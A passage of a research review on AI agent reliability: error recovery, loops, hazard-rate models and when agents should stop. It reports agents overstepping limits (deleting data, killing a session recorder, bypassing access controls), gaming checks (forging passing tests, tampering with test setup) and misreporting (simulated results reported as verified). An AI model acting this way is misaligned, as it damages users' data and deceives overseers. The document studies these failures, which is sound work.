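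Noticing an error therefore barely predicted recovery. Noticing may still help. The mistakes that agents notice may be the more serious ones, which produce more error messages but are harder to fix, and this difficulty could offset a real benefit. But on this evidence, a developer who sees an agent write "I made a mistake" in its log has little reason to expect a better outcome.

### Harmful acts in successful runs

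Rahman and colleagues also searched all the runs, including successful ones, for unsafe actions. A language model judged each candidate in the context of the whole run and flagged 65 as unsafe. None was necessary for the task. In 97% of cases the agent did not acknowledge any risk, and 75% of the actions were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

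In one of these runs, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space. It deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Another agent deleted the packages installed in its own environment. A third killed the process recording its session, and its task also counted as solved.

Irreversible destructive actions were rare in solved runs. Out of roughly 1,150 runs, one judge found 3 with such actions (0.3%) and the other found 14 (1.2%), so the true rate is uncertain. The terminal tasks ran in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems, but the same actions would have been harmful elsewhere. Even 0.3% would be serious for a company that runs thousands of agents a day on real data.

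The annotators had labelled 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps, because the labels only concern progress on the task. Deleting a directory to free space, for example, does help to build the project. An agent could therefore avoid or repair every labelled error and still take most of these unsafe actions.

The agent in the disk-space run also recovered well in the narrow sense that it noticed the obstacle, judged its cause correctly, tried something else and finished the task. Many of the unsafe actions were themselves similar attempts to overcome an obstacle, in which an agent late in a long run cleared files or freed resources to keep going. The audit did not compare how often good and poor recoverers caused harm, so it doesn't show whether better recovery makes agents safer or more dangerous.

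Some agents also faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. They did this most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic test.

### Evidence that agents did not use

Wang and colleagues at Villanova examined 95 failed runs to see whether agents had the information they needed to avoid failure. Most of these runs involved teams of agents answering research questions. In 68 runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the error before the run ended. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it.

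In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged. One agent, assigned to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances to them were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Some patients with frontal lobe damage similarly said that a card was wrong and then sorted the next one the same way.

A problem was flagged in 29 runs (31%), in 17 of them by the agent at fault or the agent directing the team. There was a response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the false belief or other fault. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. If the agent had been looping, the loop returned in another form.

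These results need more caution than the TRAVERSE figures. A language model, Claude, annotated all the runs, one instance per run, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how well people would agree with it. They did compare its annotations with earlier human labels for 88 runs. In 59% of those, Claude placed the origin of the failure within one step of the human label. The two labels had slightly different definitions, so a perfect match was unlikely.

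A bigger problem is that Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and for each one they recorded a fault whose effects lasted to the end. If an agent had used the contrary evidence to correct its belief, the run would often have succeeded and been left out of the sample. This selection nearly guarantees the finding that no response removed the fault, and it means that 88% is not an estimate of how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. The more useful result is that the evidence was present in most of the failed runs, so agents could have avoided many of these failures without new information.

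A run can also fail through no fault of the agent. In 26 of the 58 longer runs in one collection of logs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and ended the agents' work. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's human labelers blamed an agent for all 25.

### Loops and early stopping

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, an early METR study, classified 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 agent and 32 by an agent that used o1, an early reasoning model. Over a third of the GPT-4 failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared to 2 of the 32 for o1. Abandoning the task early accounted for a quarter of the GPT-4 failures and half of the o1 failures. METR took the fall in repetition as evidence that models had become better at adapting to mistakes.

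Repetition accounts for a smaller share of the o1 failures than of the GPT-4 failures, and early abandonment for a larger share, partly because each failed run went into exactly one category. When one category shrinks, the others must take a larger share. If the GPT-4 agent had stopped failing through repetition but otherwise behaved the same, early abandonment would have risen to about 40% of its remaining failures. METR adds that the o1 failures may have happened on harder tasks.

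Early abandonment, as METR counted it, was also an unsafe way to stop. The agent either gave up partway and submitted a nonsensical answer or submitted a solution without checking it, which made the failure harder to spot.

Some models still get stuck in literal loops. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, found loops in 60 of 119 failures by a Qwen model in one setting. It counted at least three nearly identical actions in a row as a loop. The paper does not report the same figure for frontier models because this rule wrongly flagged harmless behaviour, such as scrolling down a long page. It concludes that only a human reader could reliably distinguish a loop from continued effort in those models.

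In the same benchmark, GPT-5.4 had to book a ride. It found the fare and arrival time but stopped without pressing the final "Request" button. The researchers classed this as a premature stop, which it was if the user had asked for the booking. If the instruction were less clear, stopping before spending someone's money might be the right choice.

*ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to card sorting, in which the agent has to discover hidden rules from feedback. In one environment, the agent must turn on every light in a network, but each switch may also affect other lights according to logic the agent can't see. Unlike in the card-sorting studies, the agent doesn't get a short list of possible rules. People succeeded in 82% of attempts, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, in 44%.

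The researchers then read 47 of Gemini's failed runs across the four environments. Some runs had several problems.

| Problem | Runs (of 47) |
|---|---|
| Settled on a poor strategy without testing alternatives | 38 |
| Failed to use information it had already gathered | 27 |
| Repeated invalid actions despite clear negative feedback | 13 |
| Could not form a plan | 2 |

Repeating an invalid action after negative feedback is clearly perseveration. Settling on a poor strategy is often perseveration too, if the agent has already received feedback against that strategy, but the agent may not repeat any action. A search for identical commands might therefore find the 13 runs with repeated invalid actions but miss many of the 38 with poor strategies.

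The harness may have contributed to these problems. Its standard form showed the model its past actions and their results but removed its earlier reasoning to save space. A model could therefore see that it had pressed a switch but not why, which would make it easier to try the same thing again.

### Is repetition a cause or a symptom?

A loop could cause a run to fail by using up the time and steps the agent needed, or it could be what the agent does after something else has gone wrong. A harness can easily interrupt a loop, but this will rescue few runs if the original problem remains.

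Rahman and colleagues had language models sort 6,967 mistakes into families and mark each one as either a root fault, meaning a new error, or the consequence of an earlier mistake.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Share that were root faults |
|---|---|---|
| Action, such as invalid commands and repeated actions | 45% | 35% |
| Planning, such as a strategy that can't work | 24% | 46% |
| Reasoning, such as false assumptions and wrong diagnoses | 11% | 69% |
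| Tools and environment, such as a missing program | 7% | 75% |
| Recognising trouble without changing approach, and similar faults | 4% | 19% |
| Memory, such as a forgotten sub-goal | 1% | 74% |

Action faults were the most common, but they usually followed from earlier mistakes. Reasoning and planning faults made up 46% of first mistakes, and action faults only 24%. On these figures, a typical failure starts with a false belief or a bad plan, which later produces commands that don't work.

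This is weaker evidence about repetition than it seems. The researchers count an action as repeated only if it has already failed, so something must have gone wrong before it. The two judging models also agreed poorly on narrow categories such as this one (kappa 0.30), so we can't reliably estimate how often repeated actions, as a separate category, are the root cause.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) classify repetition as a symptom of an earlier error. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They put an agent that keeps clicking a dead button under "history error accumulation", where a small early mistake grows. They chose this classification, so it isn't evidence that repetition is a symptom. They did find that planning errors and memory failures accounted for a large share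 of failures on longer tasks. Two human experts agreed moderately well on the categories for 40 runs, with a kappa of 0.61.

The Villanova study gives better evidence because it identified the origin of each failure separately from its symptoms. Agents repeated steps unnecessarily in 33 of the 95 runs. The origin was a bad decision in 17 of these, an invented fact in 7 and a misread or ignored result in 6. Loops that look alike in the log can therefore need different fixes.

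Only one experiment, by Xu and colleagues, bears on whether looping causes agents to fail or is a symptom of another problem. Models that looped more also succeeded less, which is consistent with either explanation. But when the researchers told frontier models the hidden rules of the light network, the models succeeded almost every time. This suggests that the models had looped because they hadn't worked out the rules, and that this missing knowledge was the main obstacle.

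Repetition can still do harm directly. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report on the dangers of AI in business by Mandiant, Google's security firm.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that a financial company used to look for discrepancies in its accounts. The agent could read and change the billing databases. When it came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made over 15,000 paid requests to other software and disrupted live transactions.

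The corrupted value and the failed tool caused the loop here, which in turn caused the bill. The agent that waited 81 turns for a reply also repeated itself, but at little cost. The harm from a loop depends on what each repeated action costs or changes, and on whether the harness sets a limit.

Literal repetition is therefore mostly a symptom of task failure, though it can directly cause harm. The proper test would be to interrupt agents' loops at random and see whether more runs succeed, but none of these studies did that. The closest evidence is from the Villanova runs, where agents made new plans based on the same false belief and went back to looping. A limit on repeated or costly actions is useful because it caps the damage, but a low loop count is poor evidence that an agent recovers well.

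## How errors accumulate or are absorbed over a long run

Most runs in these logs were short, but an agent left alone overnight may take many times more steps. Over a longer run, errors can accumulate until the task fails, or the agent and its environment can absorb them. The outcome depends on how often the agent errs, how often it recovers, and whether one error makes the next more likely.

### Independent errors

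Suppose a task has $N$ steps, all of them necessary, and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$ whatever happened before. The chance that it gets every step right is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^N$$

At $p = 0.99$ this falls below one half at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the number of steps an agent can manage with success rate $s$:

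$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% increases $H_{0.5}$ from 69 steps to 693. A gain that looks trivial on a short test can therefore make a large difference on a long task.

The formula $p^N$ leaves out recovery, since it counts a single error as failure. Its assumption that errors are independent matters just as much. Suppose an agent misunderstands one task in a hundred, getting every step of it wrong, and does every other task perfectly. It gets 99% of steps right on average and completes 99% of its tasks however long they are, whereas $p^N$ falls as tasks get longer. Wang and colleagues at Villanova treat $p^N$ as only a baseline for these reasons.

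### The half-life of an agent

A more general approach uses the hazard rate, which is the chance that a run fails at the next step, given that it has not failed yet. If $\lambda_t$ is the hazard at step $t$, the chance of getting through $N$ steps is

$$S_N = \prod_{t=1}^{N} (1-\lambda_t)$$

This holds whether or not errors are independent, and $p^N$ is the special case where the hazard is always $1-p$.

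Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard fits METR's time-horizon data well. The hazard is the agent's rate of failure per minute of the time a human would need for the task, rather than per step. Under this model, each agent has a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing a task twice as long.

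A constant hazard also implies that the length of task an agent can complete 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons at 15 minutes for 80% and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise.

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may recover better, though Ord noted that combining results from people of different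 ability could produce the same pattern.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant hazard after a new analysis of METR's data. That analysis used a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change with time:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/c)^k}$$

Here $c$ sets the time scale and $k$ the shape. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls over time if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that the estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

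The difference matters most far from the 50% horizon. On a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with $k = 0.6$ would succeed about 35% of the time, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. If its 50% horizon is ten hours, its 99% horizon would be about nine minutes with a constant hazard but only about half a minute with $k = 0.6$. Ord adds that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so horizons at high reliability are very uncertain.

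### Falling hazard or a mixture of tasks?

A falling hazard might mean that agents fix their early problems and become less likely to fail as they go on, but the hazard can also fall when no agent becomes more reliable during any task.

Suppose that at every task length, half of the tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average hazard among surviving runs is 5.5% at the first step, about 2.2% by step 20, and about 1.1% by step 50. It falls because runs on hard tasks fail sooner, leaving mostly runs on easy tasks, even though the hazard within each task stays the same.

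Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that it applies to METR's kind of curve. If the curve is shallow enough to suggest a falling hazard, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce it exactly. So can a mixture of tasks whose hazards rise, as they would if errors compounded. Measuring the curve more precisely would therefore not show whether the hazard within each task falls, stays constant or rises.

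Repeated runs of the same task can help to separate these explanations. If the hazard within each task is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the hazard falls within tasks, two successes are rarer than that, and if it rises they are more common. In Zhao's model the relationship is

$$P(\text{both runs succeed at length } t) = S\!\left(2^{1/k}\,t\right)$$

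where $k$ now describes the hazard within a task. Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no evidence that the hazard falls. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the estimates suggested that it rises.

This result depends on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't establish this because each task has only one length. Zhao tested the assumption by giving Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which the 24-step problem was exactly the first half of the 48-step problem. The model did worse on the same 24 steps when they were part of the longer problem, getting them right in 573 of 800 runs, compared with 697 of 800 runs of the short version. The effect was larger for gpt-oss-20b. In both models, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt contributed most to the effect.

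We don't yet know whether an agent's hazard rises or falls during a real task. To find out, researchers would need to run the same task at two lengths and record at fixed checkpoints whether each run is still correct. Zhao did this only for arithmetic. When Zhao gave the second half of the arithmetic chain as a new problem, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to that of a short task. A fresh start may therefore help, provided someone can verify the value it starts from.

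### Errors that breed errors

At each step, an agent's model normally reads a record of what the agent has done so far, including its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes in that record make new ones more likely.

One experiment used a task designed to require no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn gave the model one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet when it had to answer directly, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

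The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried forward from earlier turns don't alone explain the fall. The cause might have been the length of the conversation or the models' own earlier mistakes in it.

To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of conversation length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Any decline with an error-free history must come from the length of the conversation. Accuracy fell further when a history of the same length contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of errors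 makes another error more probable.

Larger models lost less accuracy over long runs, but they were still affected by earlier errors. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors increased. The exceptions were Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.

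These models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors had no effect. An agent often can't ignore its earlier work, because it has to build on files it has written or facts it has found. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that failed attempts in the context reduced performance by 10–20% across 11 models and eight reasoning tasks. The new attempts tended to contain errors with a similar structure. Neither external feedback nor the model's own successful checking removed the effect. Thinking therefore probably doesn't protect against earlier errors in all cases.

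Wang, An and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on an agent in *The Cost of Failure*. Qwen3-8B attempted household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. In ordinary runs, it succeeded 40.1% of the time when the log contained no failed actions, and 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the log. Hard tasks probably cause both errors and failure, so this gap doesn't show that errors in the log do harm.

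The researchers then paused runs partway and inserted one to three failed actions that had changed nothing in the simulated house. For comparison, they inserted neutral turns of the same length. The agent had the same number of actions left in each case. The failed actions lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than the neutral turns did. The text of an error can therefore lower success even when the error changed nothing in the house, but the effect is small compared with the 33-point gap in ordinary runs. Longer histories of failure might have a larger effect.

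An obvious remedy is to remove old errors from the context. When Sinha and colleagues let the model see only its most recent turns, it kept going for longer. This works for a running total, which depends only on the last value, but an agent that forgets its failures may repeat them. Sinha and colleagues also asked models to check their earlier answers at every turn. The checks helped the Gemma models at first but used up their context sooner. They barely helped the thinking models, which sometimes made mistakes while checking.

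### A three-state model

A simple model can show how recovery changes a long run. At each step a run is in one of three states. It is clean if nothing is wrong, contaminated if an error has entered the agent's beliefs or work but the task can still succeed, and failed if the task is lost for good. Three probabilities control the movement between them:

- $q$, the error rate, is the chance that a clean run becomes contaminated at the next step.
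- $r$, the recovery rate, is the chance that a contaminated run becomes clean.
- $b$, the failure rate, is the chance that a contaminated run fails.

Let $E_c$ be the mean number of steps to failure from the clean state, and $E_x$ the mean number from the contaminated state. A clean run takes one step and then either stays clean or becomes contaminated, so

$$E_c = 1 + (1-q)E_c + qE_x \quad\Rightarrow\quad E_c = \frac{1}{q} + E_x$$

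A contaminated run takes one step and then recovers, fails or stays as it is. Failure adds no further steps, which gives

$$E_x = 1 + rE_c + (1-r-b)E_x \quad\Rightarrow\quad (r+b)E_x = 1 + rE_c$$

Substituting the first result into the second gives $E_x = (1 + r/q)/b$, and therefore

$$E_c = \frac{1}{q} + \frac{1 + r/q}{b}$$

The table uses $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$. The share of errors that the agent repairs before they cause failure is $r/(r+b)$.

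| Recovery rate $r$ | Errors repaired | Mean steps to failure | Chance of lasting 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 53 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 120 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 86% | 253 | 68% |

The three states come from the Villanova paper, which uses the same values of $q$ and $b$ but reports the chance of survival instead of the mean. Raising $r$ from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance of lasting 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. All of these numbers are illustrative rather than estimated from real agents.

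*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison. In 1,259 runs in which agents used computers or websites, the agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52%) without help, often within a few steps. If all the other errors had been fatal, $r$ would be slightly above $b$, and the mean would be about 89 steps with the same $q$ and $b$. But the study counted an error as unrecovered if it remained when the log ended, and some of those runs still succeeded.

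In the three-state model, a run averages $1/b$ contaminated steps before failure, or 20 here, whatever the recovery rate. Better recovery lengthens a run by adding clean steps between the contaminated ones, which will matter once the model includes harm.

The model also weakens Ord's inference that a constant hazard suggests poor recovery. In the model, the hazard starts at zero, because a run must become contaminated before it can fail, and then levels off. With $r = 0.3$, it settles at about 0.4% per step, even though the agent repairs 86% of its errors. An agent that recovers well can therefore have a nearly constant hazard, so the shape of a success curve is weak evidence of how well an agent recovers.

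### Recovery or fewer errors?

First-pass accuracy, the share of steps an agent gets right without needing to correct them, is $1-q$ in this model. Suppose $b$ is 0.05 and one agent rarely errs but never recovers ($q = 0.01$, $r = 0$), while a second errs three times as often but recovers well ($q = 0.03$, $r = 0.3$). After five steps, the first agent has a 95% chance of being in the clean state and the second has a 92% chance. After 100 steps, the chances are 37% and 62%. A short test would favour the first agent, but the second would do better over a long run.

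Improving recovery is not always the best first step for developers. Starting from an error rate of $q = 0.03$ and a recovery rate of $r = 0.1$, doubling the recovery rate raises the mean from 120 steps to 187, while halving the error rate raises it to 220. Halving the error rate always adds exactly $1/q$ more steps than doubling the recovery rate. Wang and colleagues at Villanova conclude that long-run survival in their model depends mainly on recovery, but that is partly because they varied recovery over a wide range and kept the error rate fixed. In practice, the better target depends on which rate has more room to improve. With $r = 0.01$, for example, the mean is 60 steps. Raising the recovery rate to 0.1 would double that to 120, while halving the error rate would raise it only to 100.

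The two also reinforce each other, since the formula contains the term $r/(qb)$. Training may change both at once. Wang, An and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for making valid tool calls as well as for completing ALFWorld tasks. Compared with training on task success alone, this reduced the share of runs with any error only from 18.3% to 15.8%, but it raised the success rate in those runs from 21.0% to 52.4%. The agent may have learned to recover better, or the remaining errors may have been fewer per run or easier to fix.

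### Where the model breaks down

The three-state model assumes that the next step depends only on the current state, and that $q$, $r$ and $b$ never change. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes how to fit models of this family to agent logs and test both assumptions. One test checks whether earlier steps affect the next one once the current state is known, and another can detect drift in the chance of ending the run. The method worked on controlled sets of traces, but its validation did not include raw logs from the main coding benchmarks.

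Correlated errors are the clearest problem. In the logs Rahman and colleagues studied, a wrong step made the next one more than ten times as likely to be wrong, whereas here an error has no effect on later errors once the agent has recovered. Recovery can also get harder after a failed attempt. The Villanova paper cites an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, and only 57.2% of the time after one had failed. But Duan and colleagues found that recovering from one error may also help an agent recover from later errors of the same type.

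Errors also differ in how easily an agent can fix them. Suppose half of all errors are slips with a recovery rate of 0.6, and the other half are false beliefs the agent never recovers from. The average recovery rate is still 0.3, but the mean number of steps to failure drops from 253 to 82. A high average recovery rate can therefore hide a few errors that determine how long a run lasts.

Partial recovery may help little for the same reason. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from all of their errors, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Runs with partial recovery must contain at least two errors and were probably on harder tasks, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Unrepaired errors also don't always prevent success, since about a fifth of the runs with no recovery still succeeded.

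**Damage that cannot be undone** doesn't fit the model, which has a single clean state for both the agent and its surroundings. An agent that deletes the only copy of an experiment and then finishes its task would count as clean. Some irreversible actions also ruin the task immediately, leaving no time for recovery. Adding a 1-in-200 chance of this at each clean step cuts the mean in the best row of the table from 253 steps to 117. No recovery rate could then raise the mean much above 200 steps, so any further improvement would have to come from preventing such actions.

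**Gradual drift** has no moment at which the run becomes contaminated, so $q$ and $r$ have no obvious meaning for the many failed runs without a clear first mistake. Different abilities can also decline at different rates. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models made more errors over time in recognising records they had already seen, but made none in keeping a count. Adding irrelevant text before each step made the count fail in every trial, but had a much smaller effect on processing the current record. A single error rate measured early in a run would have missed both changes.

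## From evidence of failure to giving up

An agent that keeps failing can try again, change its approach, or stop and ask for help. It can err by persisting too long or by premature handoff, which means stopping or asking for help when it could still have succeeded alone. Telling these errors apart requires an account of when giving up is right.

### When stopping is the right choice

Suppose an agent starts out 90% sure that a task is solvable, and each try at a solvable task succeeds with probability 0.3. If the tries are independent, its belief that the task is solvable after $n$ failures should be

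$$b_n = \frac{0.9 \times 0.7^n}{0.9 \times 0.7^n + 0.1}$$

| Failures so far | Belief that the task is solvable | Chance that the next try works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 14 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Belief alone doesn't settle when to stop, because a cheap try can be worth making even if it will probably fail. Let $V$ be the value of success, $h$ the value of handing the task to a person, and $c$ the cost of one more try. Another try is worth making if

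$$0.3\,b_n\,(V - h) > c$$

Each failure lowers $b_n$, so if the next try isn't worth making, no later one will be either, unless something else changes. With $V = 1$, $h = 0$ and $c = 0.1$, the agent should stop after nine failures. If $c$ is 0.02, it should stop after 14. If $c$ is 0.1 but a person could take over and the handoff is worth 0.5, it should stop after five, even though there is still a 60% chance that the task is solvable.

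The cost of each try, $c$, should include possible harm. If each try has a 1% chance of doing damage ten times as bad as success is good, $c$ rises by 0.1, and the agent should stop after five failures instead of nine, even with no one to take over. By this standard, an agent that ignores this risk will go on too long, even if its beliefs about the task are accurate.

The tries also have to be independent for these numbers to hold. Running the same command again on a system that always gives the same answer adds no evidence. Five identical failures should therefore count as one and leave the belief at 0.86, so the agent should stop repeating the command but keep working on the task.

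Failures can also make later tries worse. Suppose the chance of success on a solvable task drops from 0.3 to 0.1 after the first failure, because the failed attempt stays in the context. After five failures the agent should still be 81% sure that the task is solvable, but the next try has only an 8% chance of working. If a try needs more than a 10% chance of working to be worthwhile, continuing in the same context stops being worthwhile after the first failure. A fresh start is clearly worthwhile if it restores the 0.3 chance.

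Yang (2026) argues in *Why Retrying Fails* that this happens in practice. A coding agent called Verdent solved 76.1% of a set of software problems on the first try and 81.2% within three tries. If the tries had been independent, it would have solved 98.6%. Yang's model matches the result if the chance of success falls to 11.3% after a failure, but Yang chose that number to make it match.

Yang's other data suggest a different cause. The agent USEagent, which started afresh on each try, solved 33.2% of problems in one try and 49.5% within five. If every try had the same independent 33.2% chance of success, we would expect it to solve 86.7% within five. Old failures in the context can't explain that gap, but a mixture of easy and hard problems can, and it could explain much of Verdent's result too.

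The household-task experiment by Wang, An and colleagues gives better evidence that old failures do harm. The researchers inserted failed actions into the agent's history, and also deleted failed actions the agent had actually taken. Deleting one raised later success by 2.0–2.5 percentage points, and deleting two, in a different set of runs, raised it by 13.6–20.0 points. Deletion also shortens the history, so the gain isn't all due to removing errors.

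Costs usually rise during a run as well, because the model rereads a longer history at every call. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compares methods by

$$\frac{-\ln(1-\pi_q)}{\zeta_q}$$

where $\pi_q$ is the chance that a run of $q$ calls succeeds and $\zeta_q$ is its cost. The best point at which to cut a run short is the $q$ that makes this largest. As an invented example, suppose a short run costs $1 and succeeds 30% of the time, while a long one costs $4 and succeeds half the time. Four independent short runs cost the same as the long one and have a 76% chance that at least one succeeds. The advantage shrinks if the same hard problem defeats every run.

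### ImpasseBench

A single failed attempt is fairly weak evidence that a task is impossible. In the example above, ten failures shift the odds by a factor of about 35. One error message that names the obstacle may shift them as much, if the agent reads it properly.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents stop when they have evidence of failure. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and adds one of twelve blockers to the agent's environment.

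| What the blocker allows | Blockers | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| No repair without outside help | read-only file system; no disk space; unreadable source code; source code the agent can't edit; missing software package; sandbox lost early | Check for a permitted way to recover, then report and stop |
| Repair but not full testing | unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; sandbox lost after an edit | Save the repair and say that it is unverified |
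| Repair after a retry | one failed call to Git, the version-control program; two failed calls to the sandbox | Try again |
| Nothing to repair | the reported bug is already gone | Check, then report the mismatch |

An agent that always gives up at the first error will fail the retry cases, and one that never gives up will fail the cases that need outside help.

To separate useful effort from over-persistence, Chen and colleagues mark the step $t^*$ at which the agent has sufficient evidence. For most blockers, a program finds this step by comparing the log with a list of required observations:

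$$t^* = \min\{t : \ell_t \ge k,\; d_t = 1,\; R_t = 1\}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the length of the longest run of consecutive calls that failed in the expected way by step $t$, and $k$ is the required length. $d_t$ is 1 once the agent has seen evidence of the cause. $R_t$ is 1 once a required recovery attempt has failed. If the blocker requires no recovery attempt, $R_t$ is 1 from the start.

If the agent can't edit the source code, for example, it reaches $t^*$ after a refused edit and either a sign that another account owns the files or a refused attempt to change their permissions. For a missing package, it must also have tried to install it. A lost sandbox requires three failures in a row, because the temporary fault gives the same error twice and then clears. The bug that is already gone has a separate rule. Reaching $t^*$ shows only that the evidence was in the log, not that the model took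 it in or that no repair exists.

Chen and colleagues ran eight models a total of 19,371 times, including runs with no blocker. Each run could take up to 80 steps, and 98.5% of the runs with no blocker or a temporary one ended before reaching that limit. Agents could always end a run honestly by submitting their work with a note that they had not verified it.

In runs that needed outside help, agents reached sufficient evidence of failure 98.6% of the time, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made another 38.9 calls on average. Only 20.3% stopped within ten steps of reaching that evidence, and 34.0% continued until the budget ran out.

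In one Gemini 3.5 Flash run, the agent had to fix a bug in source code that it couldn't edit, and by step 13 it had enough evidence of this. In its later calls, it tried to get around the access controls at step 69 and tampered with the test setup at step 74. It was still working on the task when it reached the limit.

### A tool for asking a human

Chen and colleagues repeated every run with an added tool that ended the run and sent a structured report to a person. They instructed agents to use it for lasting problems the agents couldn't fix. Agents still needed 7.5 steps to reach sufficient evidence, but their behavior after that changed considerably.

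| After sufficient evidence | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Further calls, on average | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Stopped within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Used up the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Made an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The unsafe requests were attempts to get access the agent did not have, or to undermine the tests it was supposed to pass. Chen and colleagues counted a request even when the system refused it, so these figures are not rates of actual damage. Every unsafe request in these runs came after sufficient evidence, which is partly expected because the evidence usually arrived within the first tenth of the budget. The kind of blocker clearly mattered, since only one unsafe run occurred among all the runs without the tool that had a different kind of blocker or none.

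The agents may have made fewer unsafe requests only because they had less time to make them. Without the tool, there was about one run with an unsafe request for every 1,000 later calls, compared with about 0.4 with the tool. This suggests shorter runs explain only part of the fall, but the calculation treats all calls as equally risky. If agents turn to unsafe methods mainly late in a run, as in the Flash example, stopping early could explain more of the fall.

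The models differed greatly in these results for the six blockers that need outside help. Each arrow runs from the result without the tool to the result with it.

| Model | Used up the budget | Calls after evidence | Runs with an unsafe request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% → 0% | 11 → 4 | 4.1% → 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% → 0% | 10 → 2 | 0.4% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% → 1% | 56 → 14 | 4.2% → 0% |
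| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49% → 12% | 60 → 29 | 18.0% → 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% → 26% | 66 → 36 | 0.6% → 0.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% → 14% | 68 → 23 | 3.3% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 1% → 0% | 22 → 18 | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 1% → 0% | 15 → 14 | 0% → 0% |

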